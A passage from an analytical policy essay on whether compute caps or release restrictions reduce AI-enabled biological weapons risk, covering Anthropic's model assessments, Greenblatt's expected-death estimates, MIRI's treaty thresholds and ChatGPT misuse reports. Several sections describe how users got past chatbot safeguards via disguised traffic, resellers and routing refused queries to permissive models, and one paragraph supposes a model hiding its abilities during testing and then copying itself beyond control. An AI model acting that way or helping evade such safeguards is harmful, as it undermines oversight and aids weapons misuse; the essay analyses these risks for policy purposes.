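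As a rough comparison, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model from the same year, would give only limited uplift to attackers who could not otherwise develop such weapons. By Anthropic's assessments, then, the difference between a mid-range model and a leading one still mattered in 2026. This is evidence that risk had not already levelled off at Sonnet 5's capability, but it does not show how open-weight models compare.

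### How much weight these judgements can bear

These are all Anthropic's judgements about its own products. The company has a commercial reason to place a model below a threshold that would require costlier precautions, and perhaps also to make its models sound powerful. It did not build any of the biological designs that Mythos 5 produced before launch, so it cannot say whether they would have worked. It also warns that AI systems tend to do worse in real use than on well-defined tests.

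Outside reviewers who read the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agree that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises the decision for relying so much on subjective ratings, possibly from fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimate that the human participants in the biological sequence test had between two and ten times the resources that Mythos 5.1 had, so the test may understate the model's ability. Their most serious complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk, although it had let outsiders examine the model for several other dangers.

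Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside organisations that tested the newer model before release. One of them, Frontier Design, had worked on the crop exercise for Mythos 5. Such tests are useful, but the reviewers asked for someone with access to all the evidence to check the developer's conclusion.

The meaning of CB-2 has changed too. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that the threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now requires a model to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the contents list of its August *Risk Report* (2026) calls it an updated threshold. Under the older wording, a model that materially improved an expert team's chances might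 have reached CB-2. So the statement that no model has reached CB-2 is weaker evidence of how far models still have to go than Anthropic's description of what Mythos 5 can do.

Comparing these models with open-weight ones is harder. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos-class models can give guidance beyond what people can usually find online. That claim uses a pre-AI baseline, so it does not show how much the models add to what a downloaded model can provide. Anthropic's biological assessment of Mythos 5 contains no scores for general-purpose open-weight models. The VCT scores are not directly comparable, because SecureBio gave gpt-oss and its rivals only the questions without images, while Anthropic used a version that includes them.

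CAISI gave the open-weight GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview the same tests only in general science, where GLM-5.2 scored somewhat lower. Anthropic's assessment depended on strategic judgement and long projects, which exam scores measure poorly. No public test shows whether GLM-5.2 would have helped the teams in the crop exercise nearly as much as Mythos 5 did.

### An estimate in lives

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 additional people a year in expectation. His baseline was a world in which nobody released such models openly and closed-weight models had good safeguards. Anthropic now calls roughly this level of capability CB-1.

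An expected number of deaths is an average over all the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. In most years there would be no deaths at all, and in a very few there would be millions. Greenblatt started from COVID-19, which he took to have killed about 30 million people, and guessed that the models would raise the chance of a pandemic like it by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. The multiplication gives less than his headline figure:

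30,000,000 deaths × 0.1% = 30,000 deaths a year

To reach 100,000 expected deaths a year with pandemics of that size, the added chance would have to be about 0.33 percentage points a year, or one extra pandemic every 300 years. That is hard to describe as "somewhat more". Deadlier pandemics could also bring the total to 100,000, and Greenblatt says that a few extreme outcomes account for much of the expected harm. For example, an added 0.1% chance each year of 30 million deaths and an added 0.02% chance of 350 million deaths would together come to 100,000 a year. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has good evidence for the chance of a pandemic that kills 350 million people, which contributes 70,000 of the total.

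Greenblatt makes clear that the estimate is a considered guess. He thought that experts in the field would give similar figures, and he knew of more formal, unpublished models based on expert surveys. One reader thought 0.1% was too low. Another estimated that epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year between 1900 and 2023, which would be about 2.4 million people a year at today's population. An extra 100,000 deaths would raise that figure by about 4%.

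Another objection was that terrorists already have many cheap ways to kill large numbers of people and very rarely use them. If few people want to do as much damage as possible, help with biological weapons would mostly go unused. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk substantially, but replied that the probabilities in his estimate are so small that a handful of slightly competent attempts could account for them. He added that one widely reported attack could inspire others, as mass shootings have done.

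On the fourth step, Greenblatt expects deaths to keep rising as capability grows, because amateurs would become more likely to succeed and later models would help with research into new weapons. Better defences, such as much stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, would reduce the number of deaths. He thinks sufficiently advanced defences could one day remove the danger entirely, but they might depend on far more capable AI.

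### Why gpt-oss received a much lower figure

When OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Greenblatt estimated that the release would cause perhaps 2,000 deaths, one fiftieth of his earlier figure. The new figure is lower partly because he thought there was only about a 25% chance that gpt-oss would turn out, in hindsight, to have met OpenAI's "High" threshold. He put the chance for o3 at about 35%.

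That doubt alone would bring 100,000 down to about 25,000, if we treat "High" as the level he had in mind earlier and assume no deaths below it. The rest of the reduction reflects what other developers had already released. Greenblatt said the figure would have been higher if OpenAI had been the only developer publishing such models, or if the others had always been at least as careful. He did not publish a calculation, or say whether the 2,000 deaths would occur in one year or over the whole time people used the model, so this breakdown is a rough reconstruction.

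Neither estimate measures the benefit of a cap. The figure of 100,000 includes harm from any dangerous models that people have already downloaded, and the figure of 2,000 leaves out every later release. Greenblatt did not estimate how far expected deaths would rise above the level already set by released models.

Readers challenged the lower figure as well. One argued that OpenAI had tuned gpt-oss to do well on benchmarks and that the model invented so many facts that it posed almost no risk. Greenblatt considered this plausible, but noted that developers of rival open-weight models had probably done some of the same tuning. Another reader, with laboratory experience, argued that tests of knowledge miss skills that are hard to put into writing, so nobody really knows how much risk such models pose.

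### Accepting the deaths for the sake of a larger risk

Greenblatt nevertheless tentatively supported the release of gpt-oss. He was reluctant to endorse it strongly because he expected it to cause deaths, but he thought it would save more lives in the long run by making an AI takeover less likely. He put the chance of a takeover at roughly 30% and expected about 20% of humanity to die from that and other AI-related causes.

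With stakes that large, a very small reduction in risk outweighs the deaths from biological attacks. Twenty per cent of today's population is about 1.6 billion people. If a year of open-weight models caused 100,000 expected deaths, they would prevent as many deaths as they caused by reducing that toll by about one part in 16,000. Greenblatt thought open weights could do this because researchers outside the AI companies can study an open-weight model's internals, retrain it however they like and use versions that do not refuse requests. He also expected capable open-weight models to make the public and governments more aware of what AI can do.

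The same arithmetic makes the argument fragile. If open-weight releases increased the risk of a takeover by one part in 16,000, the expected death toll would be twice that from biological weapons alone. Greenblatt acknowledged that the releases might help researchers outside the companies make AI more powerful, which he considered probably harmful. One reader described a worse possibility, in which a dangerous model hides its abilities during testing, its developer publishes the weights, and the model then copies itself beyond anyone's control. Nobody can measure effects this small, so the conclusion depends on judgement about which is larger.

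Another reader doubted the benefit to research, because safety researchers had made little use of the largest open-weight models, such as DeepSeek R1, and mostly worked with much smaller ones. Developers could therefore publish small models and keep the largest to themselves, which would preserve most of the benefit until small models also became dangerous. Removing virology from a small model's training data would also matter less to customers, because those who needed it would be using a larger model anyway. Others replied that researchers did use medium-sized models and would probably move to bigger ones as the tools improved, but accepted that the benefit was very uncertain.

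For most people who do not share Greenblatt's estimate of takeover risk, his reasoning counts against open release. He valued 100,000 deaths a year at between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and doubted that the ordinary benefits of publishing the weights, rather than offering the same model through a service, were that large. Without the effect on takeover risk, he would have considered such releases harmful. He also said that accepting these deaths would probably not make sense if governments and companies could be trusted to handle future AI sensibly. An effective cap would also weaken his case for open release, because it would hold back the very powerful systems that he fears most.

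Greenblatt thought open release was worthwhile but expected it to become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research or spread and maintain themselves without human help. He also thought the biological danger would become much greater once models could significantly accelerate weapons research. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as a model that could probably speed up an expert team's work on a new weapon, which comes close to that last condition. An open-weight model of the same strength would give that help to any team able to run it, without the classifiers that protect Fable 5.

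## What a cap changes when released models stay in circulation

A cap could prevent only the danger that stronger models would add, even if that danger is large, because people would keep the models they already have. The most specific proposal for those existing models is the draft treaty with the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

### A limit below models that are already public

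MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the limits, which treat new and existing models differently.

| Activity | Rule under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers must declare the run and get approval, and the governing body can monitor or pause it |
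| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Using a model made before the treaty | Allowed, however much computation its training took |
| Further training of such a model | Allowed up to 10²³ FLOP |

MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are open-weight models from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. The treaty would forbid training a new model on the scale of gpt-oss-120b, but anyone who has a copy could keep using it. A new model trained at the limit would use a fifth as much computation as gpt-oss-120b, so it would probably be weaker than models people can already download, at least until better algorithms made up the difference.

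A cap at this level cannot reduce the help already available. Someone who could make a weapon with the help of a released model the day before the treaty took effect could still do so the day after.

The available help might even increase, because the treaty permits further training. The permitted 10²³ FLOP is only 2% of what it took to train gpt-oss, but adapting a model usually takes far less computation than creating one. MIRI estimates that a run at the 10²⁴ limit costs around a million dollars. At that rate, a run of 10²³ FLOP would cost about $100,000, and one just under 10²² FLOP, which would need no approval, about $10,000. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss showed how much further training can matter. A biology company could also legally retrain an open-weight model for legitimate work and then publish it, as in METR's example, if it stayed within the limit. The treaty also leaves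 room for exemptions for some uses, including medical technology. An exemption for medicine could let someone exceed the limit to train a model with a great deal of biological knowledge.

Freely available help could increase further if a company or a thief published the weights of a closed model trained before the cap took effect. It could reach the level of the best model that anyone had trained by that date. A cap meant to protect against biological weapons would need a separate rule about publishing those models.

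### A limit chosen for superintelligence

The treaty's main purpose is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI did not choose the 10²⁴ FLOP cap with biological weapons in mind, and it describes today's leading models as not yet dangerous "in the relevant sense".

MIRI distinguishes two possible aims for a training limit. One is to stop anyone from ever training a model more capable than existing ones. Someone who fears mass unemployment might want this, since even small improvements could eliminate jobs. The other is to stop only superintelligence or something similarly dangerous, which would allow some progress. MIRI has the second aim, but recommends a limit below today's frontier as a precaution because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take.

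The first aim is the relevant one for biological weapons. If further capability gains still matter, a model slightly better than today's could add to the risk without being close to superintelligence. MIRI's precaution also happens to serve this aim, because a limit below the frontier leaves developers little room to train anything stronger than existing models. A cap set just above the best closed-weight models might be low enough to prevent superintelligence, but it would let open-weight developers catch up with those models and release the weights.

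A low limit is harder to enforce. MIRI says inspectors would be much less likely to notice a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips than one of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips. The treaty would require monitoring for groups of chips equivalent to 16 Nvidia H100s, and MIRI admits that nobody could reliably monitor groups that small. But 16 such chips would need 730 days to reach the limit, so there would be a long time to discover them. Inspectors would also check that approved runs used only algorithms that existed before the treaty.

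### The open-weight models that would have followed

Open-weight developers tend to match the best closed-weight models after a delay. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and Epoch expected the delay to shrink. By CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 was about as capable in June 2026 as a closed-weight model from December 2025, a delay of about six months. Moonshot AI acknowledges that its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but claims it does better than some of them at rebuilding software from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of the delay in biology.

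If the pattern continues, one year's closed-weight models roughly indicate what people will be able to download the next. A cap breaks the pattern by banning the training runs that would produce the open-weight equivalents. It has to apply to the developers who are catching up as well as the leaders. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

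The table compares a cap that starts in October 2026 with one that starts a year later. It assumes that an open-weight equivalent appears six months after each closed-weight model. Only the events in the first row have already happened.

| Closed-weight model | Open-weight equivalent | Public under a cap from October 2026? | Public under a cap from October 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | June 2026 (GLM-5.2) | Yes | Yes |
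| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | December 2026 | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | March 2027 | No | Yes |
| Best model of March 2027 | September 2027 | No | Yes |
| Best model of September 2027 | March 2028 | No | No |

Neither cap would affect GLM-5.2. The earlier cap would prevent open-weight equivalents of Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5, both of which Anthropic treats as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. The later cap would come after both equivalents had appeared, along with an open-weight equivalent of a third model that nobody has built yet. All three equivalents would remain in circulation during the cap and after it ended.

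Waiting therefore raises the risk in the years after the cap begins, as well as during the delay. In the earlier invented example, the yearly risk was 0.5% when the cap took effect, and each further year of releases added 0.2 percentage points. If governments wait a year, the cap holds the yearly risk at 0.7% instead. Over the ten years after the later cap begins, the chance of at least one attack is 6.8%, compared with 4.9% if they had acted at once.

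The table depends on the assumed delay. If open-weight developers needed only three months, they would have matched Mythos 5 in September 2026, and even the earlier cap would come too late to stop that. If they needed a year, their equivalent would appear in June 2027, and only the earlier cap would prevent it. Whatever the delay, postponing the cap by a year lets through about another year's worth of open-weight models.

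### Restricting release instead of training

If the danger comes from models that anyone can download, governments could let companies train stronger models and ban only the publication of their weights. If everyone complied, the best open-weight model would get no stronger, just as under a cap. People would still benefit from stronger models through monitored services, including in medicine and in defence against disease. Regulators could also test a finished model before deciding whether its developer may publish it, whereas a compute cap has to rely on a number chosen before the model exists.

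The argument that released models make a cap too late applies equally to this alternative, because a rule on future releases cannot recall earlier ones either. Anyone who prefers restricting releases to a cap therefore needs a different reason. The usual one is that restricting releases would provide similar protection with much smaller downsides, which is true only if the safeguards on closed services work.

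In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI had internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 but lowered the rating that autumn, and executives reportedly told staff that models should not refuse so often that they blocked health researchers. The company suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities, which no law required it to do.

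Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* adds that experts in biology and terrorism reviewed some of the conversations and judged some answers lethally accurate. The Journal found similar weaknesses in most other chatbot services, including Claude and Gemini. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's safety measures had become "significantly stronger" and that it evaluates every model before release.

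OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, notes that the newspaper did not fully explain how OpenAI had detected the requests, though it strongly implied that they came from real users rather than testers. Nobody knows how many of these people meant to act on the answers, or how many others asked without being noticed. The laboratory trials also showed that accurate answers do not always give practical help. The report is still good evidence that refusals on a leading closed service sometimes failed, and it shows that OpenAI could find and cut off at least some of the people involved, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

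### Scientists who got around the safeguards

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes users with much more training. It gives five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

| User | Route to Claude | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
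| Customers of a platform for life scientists, some linked to military institutions | Traffic disguised as coming from the United States | Blocked the requests that Anthropic first investigated |
| A researcher working on a dangerous virus | American servers and an anonymous email address | Confined weeks of work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| An applicant for a grant in virus research | A reseller that served more than a dozen customers | Did not block Claude Opus 5 from drafting the whole application in about an hour |
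| Two researchers working on toxins, in separate cases | Accounts in regions where Anthropic does not offer its services | Mostly did not intervene |

The safeguards worked best in the second case. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but classifiers on the stronger models blocked the sensitive work, and Anthropic estimates that the help was limited and mainly clerical. In the toxin cases, the classifier let most of the work through by design. Anthropic built it to keep novices from making known weapons of catastrophic potential. These users were trained scientists studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons, and a classifier cannot determine from a technical question which one the user wants.

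Closed services may therefore protect best against novices, who ask obvious questions about known weapons. That is useful because much of the biological argument for a cap is about novices. Experts can present dangerous work as ordinary research, and their work often is ordinary research. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them civilian science.

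In the first case, the platform's developers also built a system that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days and later changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. A refusal by one company's model protects people only if no equally capable model will answer, and a strong open-weight model with its refusals removed will. A company's safeguards therefore become less useful each time an open-weight developer catches up with it, which supports the case for restricting release.

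Anthropic found and chose to publish these five cases, so they cannot show how often its safeguards fail. None of them involved its strongest models, which have stricter controls. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted-user programmes that check each user's identity and institution. Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a former US assistant secretary of defense, also wants to limit such tools to trusted researchers, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026).

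### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's reply

Many AI companies oppose restrictions on open weights. On 24 July 2026, 77 organisations published a letter defending open-weight models, after reports that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese ones (PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026)). The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the release of Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the leading American models.

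The signatories accepted that open-weight models have "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit them. They argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible, let outsiders find and fix weaknesses, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. In one case reported by CBS News, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on advanced closed models had misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it.

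Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei replied three days later in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He considers those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with much of the letter but not with its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

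His main example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The signatories' argument is stronger for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it soon. A defender who uses a model to identify a biological threat still has to develop a vaccine or treatment, produce it and get it to people. Open-weight models could speed up some of this work, but so could closed-weight models, and many defenders would be laboratories and health agencies that could qualify for trusted access.

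Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He would use the tests to determine whether open-weight models are more dangerous. He also wants governments to keep advanced chips out of China and to act against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. His position would restrict release only if a regulator could stop a developer from publishing a model that fails.

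A tiered system would settle that in advance. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, who also wrote *Beyond the Binary*, propose one in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, with stricter conditions for publishing more advanced models. They suggest that developers in high-stakes fields might one day give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes, as institutions now do with certain medical databases. They also want better safeguards inside the models and closer screening of DNA orders, so that society can cope with more openness.

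The proposal would preserve much of what the letter's signatories value, since most models would remain open. But giving verified users the weights is riskier than giving them access to a service, because one careless or dishonest recipient could post a copy publicly.

### Leaks and countries that refuse

A restriction on release has to keep working for as long as the stronger models exist. Compare it with a cap that fully prevents those models. If the only other dangers are weak safeguards and escaped weights, then:

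share of the cap's protection = s × w

Here *s* is the share of the added risk that safeguards remove while the weights are secure, and *w* is the chance that the weights are still secure. The table uses invented numbers to show the result after three years.

| Yearly chance that the weights escape | Safeguards remove 90% of the added risk | Safeguards remove 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 50% |
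| 5% | 77% | 43% |
| 20% | 46% | 26% |

If the weights are secure and the safeguards are good, restricting release works almost as well as a compute cap against biological weapons. The risk from escaped weights grows over time, because one escape is enough and nobody can reverse it. Even if the chance of escape is only 5% a year, the chance that the weights are still secure falls to about 60% after ten years.

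The comparison favors the cap by leaving out the ways it too could fail. Someone could train a model in secret, and the closed-weight models that existed before the cap would still be worth stealing. But under a cap, the best model a thief could steal stays about as capable as before, while a restriction on release lets companies keep training stronger ones.

Weights can also become public legally if another country allows what the first one forbids. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can already publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Özcan and colleagues give the example of gpt-oss, which OpenAI delayed for extra testing. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations.

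The investor David Sacks makes a similar objection to safety regulation in general. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he warns that a regulator would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". Anthropic agrees that testing would have to be global to work. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, if on little else, because it too has an interest in preventing an attack.

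A compute cap, like a restriction on release, depends on other countries joining, but they would have to give up more. Governments that join a cap forgo stronger models for their economies and armed forces, and they have to trust that rivals are not training such models in secret. If they restricted release instead, they could keep building stronger models and would lose only the benefits of publishing them, so more governments might agree and they would have less reason to cheat.

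However, cheating would be harder to stop in time. A training run needs large numbers of expensive chips for weeks or months, so inspectors have some chance of finding it before the model is finished. Publishing a model takes one upload, and although everyone would see that someone had broken the rule, people would already have copies by then.

For biological weapons alone, a restriction on release that most AI-producing countries joined might therefore do more good than a cap that few of them would accept. The restriction would do much less about the danger MIRI wrote its treaty to address, because an AI system could escape human control from its developer's own data centre even if nobody had published its weights.

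## Writing the test into an agreement

Suppose negotiators agreed to use marginal uplift to decide whether to have a compute cap. Their first draft might read: "Nobody may train above the limit while the resulting models would raise the yearly chance of a biological attack by more than T percentage points over the chance with the models public on date D."

They would then have to list the models, choose the date, agree how to estimate both chances, set T, decide who must prove the increase, and say when to repeat the test. Several of these choices could settle the outcome before anyone tested a model.

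### Which models count as released

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, reported on open-weight models in July 2024. A chapter of its report, NTIA's *Background*, treats a risk from open weights as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is greater than the risk from comparable closed-weight models.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
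3. It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those already released.

People who say a cap comes too late essentially have in mind the comparison with models already released. The comparison with closed-weight models suits a rule about publishing weights, but a cap would stop closed-weight models too. If negotiators kept that comparison in the test, they would ignore any danger from a closed service whose safeguards fail.

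Negotiators would also need a list of released models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Americans already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Negotiators would not need usage figures, though, because an attacker needs only one copy of the best model. They would have to find the few models strongest in biology, along with any useful specialised tools, and test them as an attacker would run them, with further training and refusals removed. Otherwise they would underestimate the help already available and so overestimate what a cap prevents.

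### A fixed date or a moving one

The agreement could update its list whenever someone publishes a stronger model, or freeze it on one date. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tolerance is 0.3 percentage points and the next round of training would bring the yearly risk to 0.9%.

| Strongest models people can download | Yearly risk with them | Increase if the list is updated | Increase over the fixed date |
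|---|---|---|---|
| Those public on the fixed date | 0.5% | 0.4 points: cap | 0.4 points: cap |
| A stronger one, published since | 0.7% | 0.2 points: no cap | 0.4 points: cap |
| One as strong as the next round would produce | 0.9% | None: no cap | 0.4 points: cap |

With an updated list, a developer who opposes the cap can defeat it by publishing the stronger model. The release adds 0.2 points of risk and brings the remaining increase within the tolerance, so the next round goes ahead and adds another 0.2. The developer gains nothing from publishing if the date is fixed, and the cap holds the risk at 0.7%.

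The last row shows the drawback of a fixed date. People can already download a model as strong as any the next round would produce, so stopping that round protects nobody. The cap stays in force anyway, because the agreement still requires comparing new models with a list that is years old.

Negotiators could reduce this problem by letting only certain events change the list, such as a release from a country outside the agreement or a theft of weights. Releases by the signatories' own developers would not count. The list would then stay closer to the help people can actually get, though a company might still deliberately leak its weights. Governments should also announce a date that has already passed. MIRI imagined its agreement taking effect one to two years after the proposal, which would give developers plenty of time to publish before a date they knew in advance.

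Developers have other reasons to publish the weights of strong models, so an updated list could unintentionally weaken the case for a cap. The House Homeland Security Committee wants the United States to build an open-weight alternative to the Chinese models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes protecting leading companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security, if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. But if the evaluators compared it only with the latest releases, every scheduled release would make the next one easier to approve.

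China's policy may matter more, since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), China's government proposed in October 2026 to add 40 technologies, including some AI models, to its export-control list. Exporters must register in the meantime, but it is unclear what counts as exporting a model. If the rules limited the publication of weights, the list of released models would grow more slowly, and the choice between a fixed and a moving date would matter less.

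### What to measure

The draft clause requires an estimate of the chance of an attack. Neither test scores nor laboratory trials measure that chance, so negotiators would need a model of the whole risk.

In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published a method for building one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply four quantities:

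expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

They divide the chance of success into stages, ask experts to estimate each one with a range, and combine the ranges by computer simulation.

Before estimating the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues set a baseline, the value of each quantity when attackers make little or no use of AI. They rely heavily on how often such events have happened, and on case studies and incident reports. An expert in the field then reviews each scenario. To test this review, they gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of them falsified, and he objected to all three.

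So far, they have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. Biology has no comparable record of incidents, and Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent attacks sets only an upper bound on the risk. After 30 years without a certain kind of attack, we could be 95% confident only that its yearly chance was below about 10%. A true chance of 0.1% would easily fit that record, and even with a true chance of 5%, 30 years without an attack would occur about one time in five. This uncertainty is far larger than a tolerance of 0.3 percentage points.

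A record without attacks also doesn't show how many people tried, or at which stage they gave up. Governments may have intelligence about this, while companies know what their models can do, so neither can complete the estimate alone. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra said that researchers find it very hard to test the whole path to an attack, so they rely on "snapshots" of parts of it. Experts could fill some gaps with judgement, but Murray and colleagues expect fewer people to know both AI and biology than both AI and cybersecurity. A single risk model can take such a person up to a month of part-time work. A biologist might also not notice a falsified probability, because there is so little data to check it against.

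The baseline also differs from the draft clause's baseline, which already includes the released models. The method can be adapted, because the experts estimate each quantity for about five levels of AI capability. Negotiators could subtract the risk at the released models' level from the risk at the next models' level. They would need a suitable benchmark to define those levels, but the VCT is made up of many small multiple-choice questions, a format that Murray and colleagues avoid. They also warn that their method probably underestimates risk when rare, extreme outcomes cause much of the harm, as they do in Greenblatt's estimate of deaths from biological attacks.

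Modelled risk is therefore too uncertain to decide by itself whether a cap applies. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that companies use risk estimates to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, then base decisions mainly on tests of those capabilities. Negotiators could likewise ask experts, once, what gain in novices' laboratory success would correspond roughly to T, and write that gain into the agreement. The conversion would still be a guess, but everyone could see it and argue about it before knowing any model's result.

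### How much increase to tolerate

Koessler and colleagues argue for stating a tolerated increase in risk in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, in their example, would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill so many more people. Similarly, a model that raised the yearly chance of an attack by a tenth, from 5% to 5.5%, would add 500 times as much risk as one that doubled it from 0.001% to 0.002%. A tolerance written as a percentage of existing risk would also allow larger increases as that risk rose.

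Uplift studies usually give relative results, such as Hong and colleagues' factor of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task. Converting a relative result into an absolute increase in risk requires two numbers that are not known for biological attacks: how many people would attempt one, and how often they would succeed without the model.

Other industries offer little guidance on the right level. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the limits that regulators set for accidents killing 1,000 people, for instance in the transport of dangerous substances. The limits ranged from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion. Greenblatt's guess for the added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 is somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. That is at least a thousand times the loosest of those limits, for an event with about 30,000 times as many deaths. If his guess is even roughly right, such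 models would fail any tolerance borrowed from these industries. Governments would therefore do better to debate his guess than the exact value of T.

The period over which an agreement counts attacks also matters. Koessler and colleagues think twelve months would suit companies' planning, but point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years. An agreement that counted only attacks within a year of a model's release would miss those that took longer to prepare. Any agreement would also need to limit the total increase since the fixed date, not just the increase at each review.

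Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could also shrink the measured increase by counting the models they expect competitors to release as part of the existing risk. Each company may then behave recklessly partly because it assumes that the others will. Governments could reason in the same way about each other's companies. To avoid this, the agreement should treat expected releases as part of the danger that the cap would prevent, and leave them off the list of models already public. NTIA similarly says of present models that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

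Whoever makes the estimates will also have a reason to distort them. Koessler and colleagues worry that companies will use the uncertainty to produce low estimates of their own models' risk. Because the clause measures a difference, a company could also pass by exaggerating how dangerous the released models already are, while a supporter of the cap could gain by understating that danger. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. Separate assessors could also estimate different stages of an attack, making it harder for any one of them to skew the total.

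### Who has to prove what

Hong and colleagues' trial, which found no gain on its main measure, shows how much the result of the test depends on who bears the burden of proof. A rough 95% interval for the models' effect on novices' success rate runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. If the agreement tolerated a gain of up to 5 points, neither a supporter of a cap who had to prove a larger gain nor a developer who had to prove a smaller one could do so from this trial, because the interval includes values on both sides of 5 points. If models made no difference, ruling out a 5-point gain with reasonable reliability would take nearly 300 people in each group.

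NTIA's report placed the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. In its *Recommendations*, the agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were appropriate at the time or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor the risks instead, and said that restrictions "should require significant evidence of risk". For each danger, officials would choose warning signs, set a threshold for each, and prepare a response in case a model crossed it. NTIA also argued that a ban would make it harder to gather evidence. The accompanying fact sheet (NTIA, 2024) advised against restrictions only for the systems available at that time.

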